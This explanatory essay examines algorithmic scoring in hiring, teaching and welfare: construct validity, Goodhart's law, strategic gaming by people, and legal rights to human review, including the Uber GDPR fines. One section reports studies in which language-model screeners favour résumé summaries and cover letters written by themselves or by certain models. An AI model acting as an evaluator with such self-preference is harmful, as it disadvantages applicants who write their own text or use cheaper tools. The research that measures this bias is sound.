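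Jacobs and Wallach mention two teachers scored by similar models, both from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, who had taught for over 26 years, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Two cases cannot show how common such results are, but it is hard to believe that Clifford's teaching changed that much in a year.

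The Houston district nevertheless defined an effective teacher by these scores. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over the next few years, it reported that 20% to 25% of these teachers left each year.

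The teachers and their union sued. In May 2017 the court ended part of the case but allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to continue. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores it received. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. A teacher facing dismissal therefore had no real way to show that her score was wrong.

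That reasoning is about whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. In a footnote, the court separated this from the question of whether a correctly calculated score measures effective teaching. Judges may not demand much on the second question. Midpage's summary of the case, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), cites a 2016 Tennessee ruling that upheld similar scores as a blunt but permissible tool, because the law required only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. A measure with very little construct validity can meet that standard.

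The Houston case ended in a settlement in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice stopped the district from using value-added scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's conditions.

### A test for predicting the wrong outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health algorithm when it was already in wide use. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of discriminant validity that developers could run before deployment. The analyst names at least one acceptable outcome and one that the system should not be predicting, then checks whether the system's scores predict the acceptable outcome better than the other.

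Suppose that a law school wants to know whether its admissions scores predict success or merely race. Using one set of past students, the analyst converts the scores into probabilities for each outcome separately. A particular score might mean a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white. She then takes a second set of students and calculates a loss for each outcome, which is small if the probability was close to what happened and large if it was far off. With one acceptable outcome, she calculates for each student

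Δ = loss for the unacceptable outcome − loss for the acceptable outcome.

The system passes if Δ tends to be above zero by more than chance would explain. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the analyst ranks each student's losses from smallest to largest. With three acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, the unacceptable one will have an average rank of 2.5 if the system predicts all four equally well. The system passes if the average is significantly above 2.5. A failure is inconclusive, because the system may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small to tell.

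Coston tried this on data about American law students. She trained a model to predict from admission test scores and college grades whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but failed when it was race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students.

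This failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Even with a useless score, an analyst could give every student a 93% chance of being white, and her average loss would be about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale Coston used. For above-median first-year grades, she could do no better than giving everyone a 50% chance, with a loss of about 0.69. A useless score would therefore fail too. Another of Coston's figures is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. If one white and one non-white student are picked at random, the white student has the higher score about 89% of the time. The equivalent figure for students with above-median and below-median first-year grades is 63%, so the model does seem to distinguish students by race better than by grades.

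Coston also tested whether COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict that a defendant is under 25. The scores failed this test, but the same caution applies, since even in the highest-scoring quarter, only 31% of defendants were under 25. The result was borderline when race replaced age as the unacceptable outcome.

Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because, as Coston explains, a system can predict re-arrest better than it predicts age or race even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for reoffending. The analyst also has to think of the unacceptable outcome in advance. Coston advises developers whose system fails to reconsider what they are trying to predict, rather than adjust the model until it passes.

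### When nobody can record a better outcome

The hospital in Obermeyer's study already had data on patients' illnesses, so an alternative to predicting costs was easy to find. An employer that wants to replace supervisors' ratings has a harder task. It could use sales, length of service or colleagues' opinions, but sales depend on the territory, length of service depends on what other jobs are available, and opinions depend partly on popularity.

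Collecting more data about employees may not solve this. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discusses systems that estimate employees' engagement from their emails and other digital activity. Developers often train such systems to reproduce questionnaire answers or managers' ratings, so the systems have the same faults as those measures and intrude much further on employees' privacy. Employees who know they are being monitored may also change their behaviour, which can make the measure worse.

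Defenders of formulas can reply that people face the same difficulty. A manager who chooses staff by interview also has some idea of a good employee, but she may never state it, and it is hard to test. Others can inspect a system's target if its developers disclose it. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in the health algorithm because they knew it predicted costs.

Choosing which outcome to predict is also partly a value judgement. The makers of the health algorithm had a reason to predict costs, because the programme was partly meant to save money. A hospital that mainly wants to save money and one that mainly wants to help the sickest patients could accept all the study's findings and still choose to predict different outcomes. Jacobs and Wallach agree that such disputes are about values and that measurement alone cannot settle them. They object when developers make the choice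 without saying so, because the people it affects then have little chance to challenge it.

People who hold the measurement view don't require a perfect outcome. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a system on one proxy and testing it against several others that experts consider reasonable. For example, an employer could train a system on supervisors' ratings and check whether colleagues and customers also rate the high scorers well. If they don't, the employer knows that its choice of outcome strongly affects who gets the job.

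If none of the available outcomes is good enough, Coston and colleagues want institutions to consider not building the system. Somebody must still make the decision, so this helps only if people can judge the target better than the system can. A principal who regularly watches a teacher's lessons may be able to do so, but a manager who interviews a stranger for half an hour is less likely to.

Even a perfect choice of outcome would not supply missing facts, such as the reason for the gap in a carer's résumé.

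## The view that measures fail once people are judged by them

Once a job applicant learns that a system penalises gaps in résumés, she can hide hers by dating her jobs by year instead of by month, or by describing two years at home as freelance consulting. People dismissed for poor work can do the same, so employers can then infer less from a résumé without a gap. Those who stress Goodhart's law expect most measures to become less informative in this way, even measures that, unlike health spending as a proxy for health, worked well at first.

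### From monetary policy to the classroom

The psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart arrived at the idea separately, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote both in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell, writing about social indicators, warned that the more officials rely on an indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, was writing in 1975 about attempts to manage the British money supply using relationships found in past data. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noticed the problem first, although the usual citation for Campbell's law dates from 1979.

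The best-known wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 discussion of audits of British universities. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, because he described only a tendency.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding people on a measure can do harm even when nobody cheats. In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks gives her a reason to take time from the others, so an employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may do better to pay a flat salary. Teaching is an example. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, opponents of high-stakes testing worried that teachers would cut subjects such as social sciences to concentrate on reading and mathematics.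 A mathematics score could then still measure mathematics accurately but be a worse proxy for a pupil's education, because good marks in the tested subjects would no longer be a sign that the school had taught the others well.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that these sayings run together.

*Regressional* failure occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect proxy. People with the highest scores on an employer's test tend to have been lucky as well as able, so on average they are less able than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team on height alone.

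*Extremal* failure arises when an institution selects people unlike those it learned from. Suppose a recruiter finds that, among staff who had held between one and four jobs in the previous ten years, those with more jobs had broader skills. If she ranks new applicants by their number of jobs in that period, people who have had fifteen will rank highest, though many of them may have had trouble keeping a job.

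*Causal* failure comes from the institution's own intervention. Suppose a job centre notices that clients who take an optional computing course find work sooner, mainly because the most motivated clients sign up. If the centre makes the course compulsory, it can no longer use the certificate to tell who is motivated. In a related example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking may raise their results on two tests, but the correlation between the tests will probably fall.

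*Adversarial* failure occurs when people with their own goals respond to the measure. A teacher whose job depends on her pupils' results may correct their answers before she hands them in. This is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires people to know how an institution judges them, so keeping a formula secret does not protect against the other three.

### What a score of 130 is worth

A short calculation shows how large the regressional effect can be and what gaming adds to it. Suppose that applicants' ability has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that a test adds random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If ability (A) and error are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the expected ability of someone with a score of S is

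E[A | S] = 100 + (S − 100) × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(error)).

Both variances are 10² = 100, so the fraction is one half. An applicant who scores 130 is 30 points above the average, so their expected ability is 15 points above it, or 115.

Now suppose that applicants also game the test, and that gaming adds a third independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The total variance rises to 300, the fraction falls to one third, and the same score of 130 implies an ability of 110. The mean is set to zero, even though people game the test to raise their scores, because an employer can subtract any boost that everybody gets, and the harm comes from some people gaming more than others.

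*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the variances can apply the formula and stop expecting too much of high scorers. But the correction does not rank applicants more accurately. Scores account for half of the variance in ability without gaming and a third with it.

The result also depends on who games the test. If gaming has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, because able people are better at preparing for tests, the score's correlation with ability is 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 of a test that nobody games. If weaker applicants game more, so that the correlation between gaming and ability is −0.5, the score's correlation with ability drops to 0.35.

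The assumption of normal distributions matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the gap between measure and target is extremely large. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the target worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants buy the answers and score 150 whatever their ability, while nobody else games the test. Only about seven honest applicants will score above 145. An employer that raises the cutoff from 130 to 145 would therefore lower the average ability of those it accepts from about 111 to about 102.

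### When people and predictions change each other

Computer scientists study gaming under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a rule for classifying people. Contestant learns about the rule and may spend money or effort to change his record before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original record, so it must take his response into account when choosing the rule.

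Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose original credit score is above 600. A loan is worth £300 to each applicant, and raising a score costs £10 a point and makes nobody more likely to repay. With a cutoff of 600, applicants who started between 570 and 600 will buy the points they lack. If the lender sets the cutoff at 630 instead, only people who started above 600 will reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. But creditworthy applicants who started between 600 and 630 now have to spend up to £300 to get a loan they already deserved.

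The higher cutoff works only because everyone pays the same price per point. An applicant who pays £5 a point can pass with a starting score just above 570, while one who pays £20 has to start above 615. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs can take any form, finding even a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

A prediction can also change the person it describes even if she does nothing to game it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes people's behaviour or outcomes, and the model no longer fits.

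Suppose a pupil has a 60% chance of failing without help. Her school offers more tutoring the higher her predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk lowers her actual risk by half a point. If the school predicts 60%, her risk falls to 30% and the prediction is wrong. If it then predicts 30%, she gets less tutoring and her risk rises to 45%. As the school repeats this, its prediction approaches 40%, the only prediction that is still accurate after the school acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem of predictions changing their own outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. Later scholars replied that an accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction.

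Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, goes further and proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose an employment service trains only clients whose predicted chance of finding work is at least 40%, and one client has a 50% chance with training and 30% without it. Predictions of 50% and 30% would both be accurate, so checking accuracy gives the service no reason to choose the one that gets her trained.

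### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

American schools provided some of the clearest evidence of gaming. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* reports that teachers in California could receive as much as $25,000 in merit pay if their schools made large gains in test scores, and that in other states entire staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools by combining two signs, unexpected swings in a class's test scores and suspicious patterns in its pupils' answers, such as the same string of answers on many papers.

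Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened. They warn especially about "bright line rules", under which a small difference in results can decide whether a school or pupil faces a penalty.

In 2002 the district retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Jacob and Levitt reported in a companion paper, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, that scores fell sharply in the classrooms their method had flagged. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains, so large gains alone were not a sign of cheating.

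If about one classroom in twenty cheats, test scores can still be a good guide to what most pupils have learned. Cheating is a much bigger problem if a district rewards only the top few per cent of classes, because the cheats will be concentrated there, like the applicants who bought the answers. Under a system like Houston's, which rated teachers on their pupils' improvement, an honest teacher who took over a class with falsified results would also look ineffective, because the pupils' starting scores would be too high.

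### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let people write a letter that fits a particular job with almost no effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it was tailored to the job.

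Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $25.67. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half on an application. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers valued a tailored proposal mostly as evidence of effort. This fits the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory that a signal is informative because able people find it easier to produce.

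The average grade later rose from 5.16 to 7.50, and proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.88. But employers came to value a better proposal less. By 2024 an improvement of one standard deviation was worth only $14.85 to them, and even that may have been too much. Before ChatGPT, hired workers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to get a five-star result for each extra point on their proposal. Afterwards the difference was practically zero. The later sample was smaller, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer had lower grades.

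Galdin and Silbert also simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if employers had no written proposals to go on. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for less able workers. The simulation does not allow for employers finding new ways to assess people.

Employers did begin to rely more on other information. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the fact that only some of the platform's workers had access to the AI tool. After its introduction, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers, while employers gave more weight to work histories. Galdin and Silbert estimated a similar shift. A one-standard-deviation increase in a worker's reputation score went from being worth as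 much to employers as a $27.96 price cut to being worth as much as a $46.24 cut. Past jobs are harder to fake than a letter, but relying on them puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and more than 80% of applicants in the later period had never won a job on the site.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters most for weaker applicants. This resembles the calculation in which weaker applicants gamed the test more and the score lost much of its value. The improved letters did not lead to more interview invitations, because AI mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

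Employers rewarded tailored proposals before ChatGPT, yet the proposals were still informative, which does not quite fit Strathern's wording. They stopped being informative when workers could produce them without effort. A target can remain a good measure as long as capable people find it easier to reach than others do.

### Language models on both sides

Many employers now also use language models to screen applications, which gives applicants something new to exploit. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. They measured bias as how much more often a model chose its own version than the human one, after adjusting for features of the writing.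 In the major models this difference ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. A difference of 70 points means the model chose its own version 85% of the time.

In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumé summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Instructing the models to ignore where a text came from, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, and they compared two summaries without access to the rest of the résumé or a job description.

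The bias may be much smaller when the scoring model has more information about the candidate. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored an average of 0.45 points above the typical letter for the same candidate, and letters by the least favoured scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain was 0.12. For comparison, the strong and weaker groups of candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points when scored on their CVs alone.

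Even a small advantage can decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, 25 strong candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop, while 25 weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the strong candidates lost their places in the top 25 because of this difference, in addition to about two who would have lost them anyway through random variation in scoring. People who can't pay for a better model are in the same position as the loan applicant who has to pay £20 a point.

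Pagan and colleagues compared AI models only with one another, so their results do not show how someone who wrote her own letter would do. None of the candidates had applied for the jobs. Similarity to the job advertisement raised the letters' scores more than any other feature, and an applicant can get that similarity by pasting the advertisement into a chatbot.

### When the response is real improvement

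Defenders of measurement reply that people often respond to a test by learning the subject. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when an evaluator can encourage learning instead of gaming. Suppose an hour of study raises a student's exam and homework marks by 2 points each, while an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 3 points. If homework counts for half of the final grade, an hour of study raises that grade by 2 points and an hour of copying raises it by 1.5. Copying raises the grade more than study does once homework counts for more than two-thirds of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable grading rule can bring about a given division of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. On this account, an institution that sees a lot of gaming may have chosen the wrong weights.

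*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing something that affects the outcome, and gaming as changing something that does not. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) mentions that people might raise their credit scores by taking out more credit cards or by moving to a better-paid job. Extra cards do not improve a borrower's ability to repay, but a higher salary does, so a lender should welcome the job change.

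Improving is usually harder than gaming the measure. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people's choices depend on how hard it is to improve and how far they are from the cutoff. When improving is moderately hard, people near the cutoff improve, but those far below it find it too hard. When improving is very hard, everyone who responds games the measure. An agency that wants claimants to gain a qualification may therefore achieve more by paying for the course than by adding points for the certificate.

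Defenders also argue that a degraded measure may be better than none. With the earlier numbers, an employer who hires the top tenth of scorers gets people with an average ability of 112.4 if nobody games the test and 110.1 if people do. Choosing at random gives 100, so gaming removes a little under a fifth of the benefit. The employer should also compare the test with whatever would replace it, since applicants can rehearse for an interview too. This argument is strong for a test that people game moderately, but weak for the proposals on Freelancer.com, which stopped predicting good work altogether. The argument also leaves out what applicants spend on gaming and any useful work they neglect in order to do it.

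### How to tell gaming from improvement

The most direct check is a second measure of the same quality that nobody has had a reason to game. If a school's results rise after the district attaches bonuses to them, researchers can see whether its pupils also do better on a different, no-stakes test. If so, the pupils have probably learned more. To find out whether teachers have neglected other work, researchers need the second test to cover what the first leaves out.

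An employer can use a supervised retest in the same way. In the worked example, if random error were the only problem, people who scored 130 would average 115 on a second test with fresh questions, because luck doesn't carry over. An average of 110 would point to gaming. The employer would need to know how much random error the test had before people started to game it, which is a reason to measure that error early.

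When a retest is impossible, researchers can check whether a measure predicts later performance as well as it used to, as Galdin and Silbert did with five-star ratings. Employers see the later performance only of people they hire (the selective labels problem), so this check works best if they also hire a few people with low scores.

The check should also cover people with very high scores separately. In the example of the 100 applicants who bought the answers, the correlation between score and ability across all 10,000 applicants falls only from 0.71 to 0.66, even though more than nine in ten of those scoring above 145 cheated.

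## The view that a human reviewer must supply what is missing

An employer can use a retest to find out that applicants have been gaming a test, but not to learn why one of them has a two-year gap in her résumé. Advocates of human review want somebody to ask her about the gap. They can accept that formulas combine recorded facts more consistently than people do, but they argue that an institution also needs officials who can look beyond the record and act on what they find. Political scientists and lawyers call this freedom to choose between outcomes *discretion*.

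The political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of the considerable freedom that teachers, police officers, social workers and others have in dealing directly with the public. A law may promise help to families in need, but a caseworker decides whether to believe what a particular mother says about her income. Lipsky argued that such decisions add up to the policy that people experience. He also doubted that governments could do without them, because many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance. The public wants officials to be impartial but also to make allowances for special circumstances.

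Computers have since taken over much of this work. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced the change in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials dealt with individual cases and had ample discretion. Later they entered each case into a computer, which narrowed their choices. Eventually software handled ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly maintained the system, answered questions from the public or dealt with objections. Bovens and Zouridis thought the agencies now applied the law almost perfectly, but they worried about fairness in difficult cases. They also saw that discretion had moved to the system's designers, who decide how to turn a law into code without meeting the people it affects.

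Reuben Binns defends human judgement on different grounds in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He starts from individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A predictive model cannot do this, because it produces its score by generalising from earlier cases. People may therefore have a reason to want a human decision even when the model is more accurate. A reviewer who only repeats the system's calculation does not provide individual justice either, though whether institutions owe it to everyone is a moral question.

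### Five jobs for a reviewer

People who call for a human in the process may want that person to do any of five jobs. Suppose software at a benefits agency compares claims with bank records and finds that one claimant has savings above the legal limit. It recommends stopping her payments, and the case goes to a reviewer.

The claimant may be holding the money for her disabled brother, a *fact absent from the record*. The reviewer can learn this only from someone outside the office, so she must be able to contact the claimant, ask for proof and wait for it. The reviewer may spend only half an hour on the case, but it could stay open for weeks, so she also needs the authority to keep the payments going in the meantime.

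In other cases everyone agrees on the facts, and the agency needs *a judgement about whether an unlisted circumstance matters*. Suppose the claimant's savings include an insurance payment for furniture she lost in a fire, and the rules exempt some kinds of savings but do not mention this one. More data would not settle whether lawmakers meant the savings limit to cover a case like hers. Somebody has to decide that, and they need the legal power to make an exception, which a front-line reviewer may not have.

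The account could also belong to another woman with the same name. A reviewer who can see the bank's original entry and compare dates of birth may need only a few minutes to detect such an error. If she sees only the software's output, she may not find the mistake however long she looks. She also needs a way to correct the entry at its source, or the same false match may return the following month.

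A claimant may want a hearing and reasons even if the agency has made no mistake. To give reasons, the reviewer must know what the software relied on, something the Houston school district could not explain to its teachers. The claimant needs time to prepare a reply, and the reviewer must be free to change the outcome after hearing it.

Finally, the public may want *someone answerable*, a person who must justify the decision to a court or a legislature. This job requires authority over the system, including the power to stop using it if it keeps making the same mistake. A junior reviewer does not have that power, although her name may be on the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over.

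These jobs take very different amounts of time. If the software flags 1,000 claims a week, comparing dates of birth for five minutes per claim takes about 83 hours, or the work of two or three full-time staff. A 45-minute conversation with each claimant takes 750 hours, or 20 staff. An agency that promises conversations but budgets only for date comparisons will have reviewers who approve recommendations they have had no time to question. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets encourage this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of oversight policies, Ben Green questions whether people can do what such policies expect of them at all.

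### Hearings and verification in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. The city sent the recipient a letter explaining why it proposed to stop the payments, and she could reply in writing. But she could not appear before the official who made the decision, and she could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

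The Court held that constitutional due process required a hearing first, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on while she waited. It also thought written replies were unrealistic for many recipients, who had little education and could not pay for professional help. They also could not rely on the caseworker to present their side, since he had usually gathered the evidence against them. The Court therefore required advance notice with reasons, a chance to give evidence in person and question hostile witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and explain the decision and the evidence for it.

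A hearing of this kind gives the claimant a good chance to supply a missing fact or point out an error. It helps the woman with the insurance money less, because the Court required the decision to rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. She could prove where the money came from and still lose if the rules made no exception for it.

The Court soon limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost. The result differed from the one in welfare cases partly because disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court considered more dependable than the evidence in welfare cases. How much of a hearing the Constitution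 requires therefore depends partly on how much judges trust the record.

Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a US agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing databases generally may not reduce or stop a person's federal benefits until it has independently verified the information. The agency must also notify the person of its findings and give her time to contest them, usually at least 30 days unless the programme's own rules set a different period.

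The Act is unusually specific about what an agency must verify. If the match concerns money, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. The second requirement would help the claimant who was keeping her brother's savings. The Act also has exceptions. For example, an agency's data integrity board can waive independent verification if the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another federal programme paid her, and the board is highly confident that the information is accurate.

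### The European right to human intervention

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies as well as public agencies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An analysis in the National Law Review lists loss of income, denial of credit and rejection of a job application as examples.

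There are three exceptions. An institution may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. But this intervention can come after the automated decision. Someone who loses her income on Monday may have a right to human review and still be unable to pay her rent on Friday, the problem the hearing in *Goldberg* was meant to prevent.

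The word "solely" gives companies a way round the rule, since they can pay an employee to approve whatever the system recommends. EU data protection regulators tried to close this gap in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018). Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. When someone asks for a review of an automated decision, the reviewer should also consider any additional information that person provides. This can bring in facts outside the record, but the person requesting the review has to know which facts matter.

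The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could deny having made a decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked. By the same reasoning, Austria's employment score might count as an automated decision if caseworkers relied heavily on it, even though it was meant only as a second opinion.

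To contest a score, a person needs to know what affected it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

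This kind of explanation could help the carer with a gap in her résumé. If she learns that she would have passed without the gap, she knows the reason for it is worth mentioning. The explanation would not help someone whose missing fact is unrelated to anything in the record, because no change to the recorded data would point her to that fact.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European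 headquarters are in the Netherlands.

Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it detected signs of possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. These are judgements about a driver's intentions, which no record contains. A driver may have taken a longer route because the police had closed a road or because the passenger asked him to. He could explain this in a short conversation, but the software would already have deactivated his account.

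The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority accepted that a company could avoid the ban with human review. But according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* (2026), it added that the review must be able to change the outcome.

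Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that it has human reviews and lets drivers dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one reason in one year, so it does not show how many drivers lost income through temporary suspensions. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

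Uber's €825m fine is almost 2% of its worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). It is also the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

An earlier dispute, in which Uber did claim to have used reviewers, shows more about what counts as review. Four drivers went to court after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reports that for three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the result. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working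 conditions, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the reviews merely symbolic. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling.

For platform workers, EU lawmakers have since gone beyond Article 22. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can also demand written reasons, discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review. These requirements cover most of the five jobs, but a platform's own rules still determine whether a reviewer can make an exception for unforeseen circumstances.

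### What may change in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen Article 22. At present, a company that claims automation was necessary for a contract may have a weaker case if a human could make the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, having a human alternative available would no longer be enough to defeat that claim. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past cases for the European Trade Union Institute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes their conclusion that Uber would have been in a stronger position to defend automated fraud detection, and that the drivers could have found it harder to get the data they needed.

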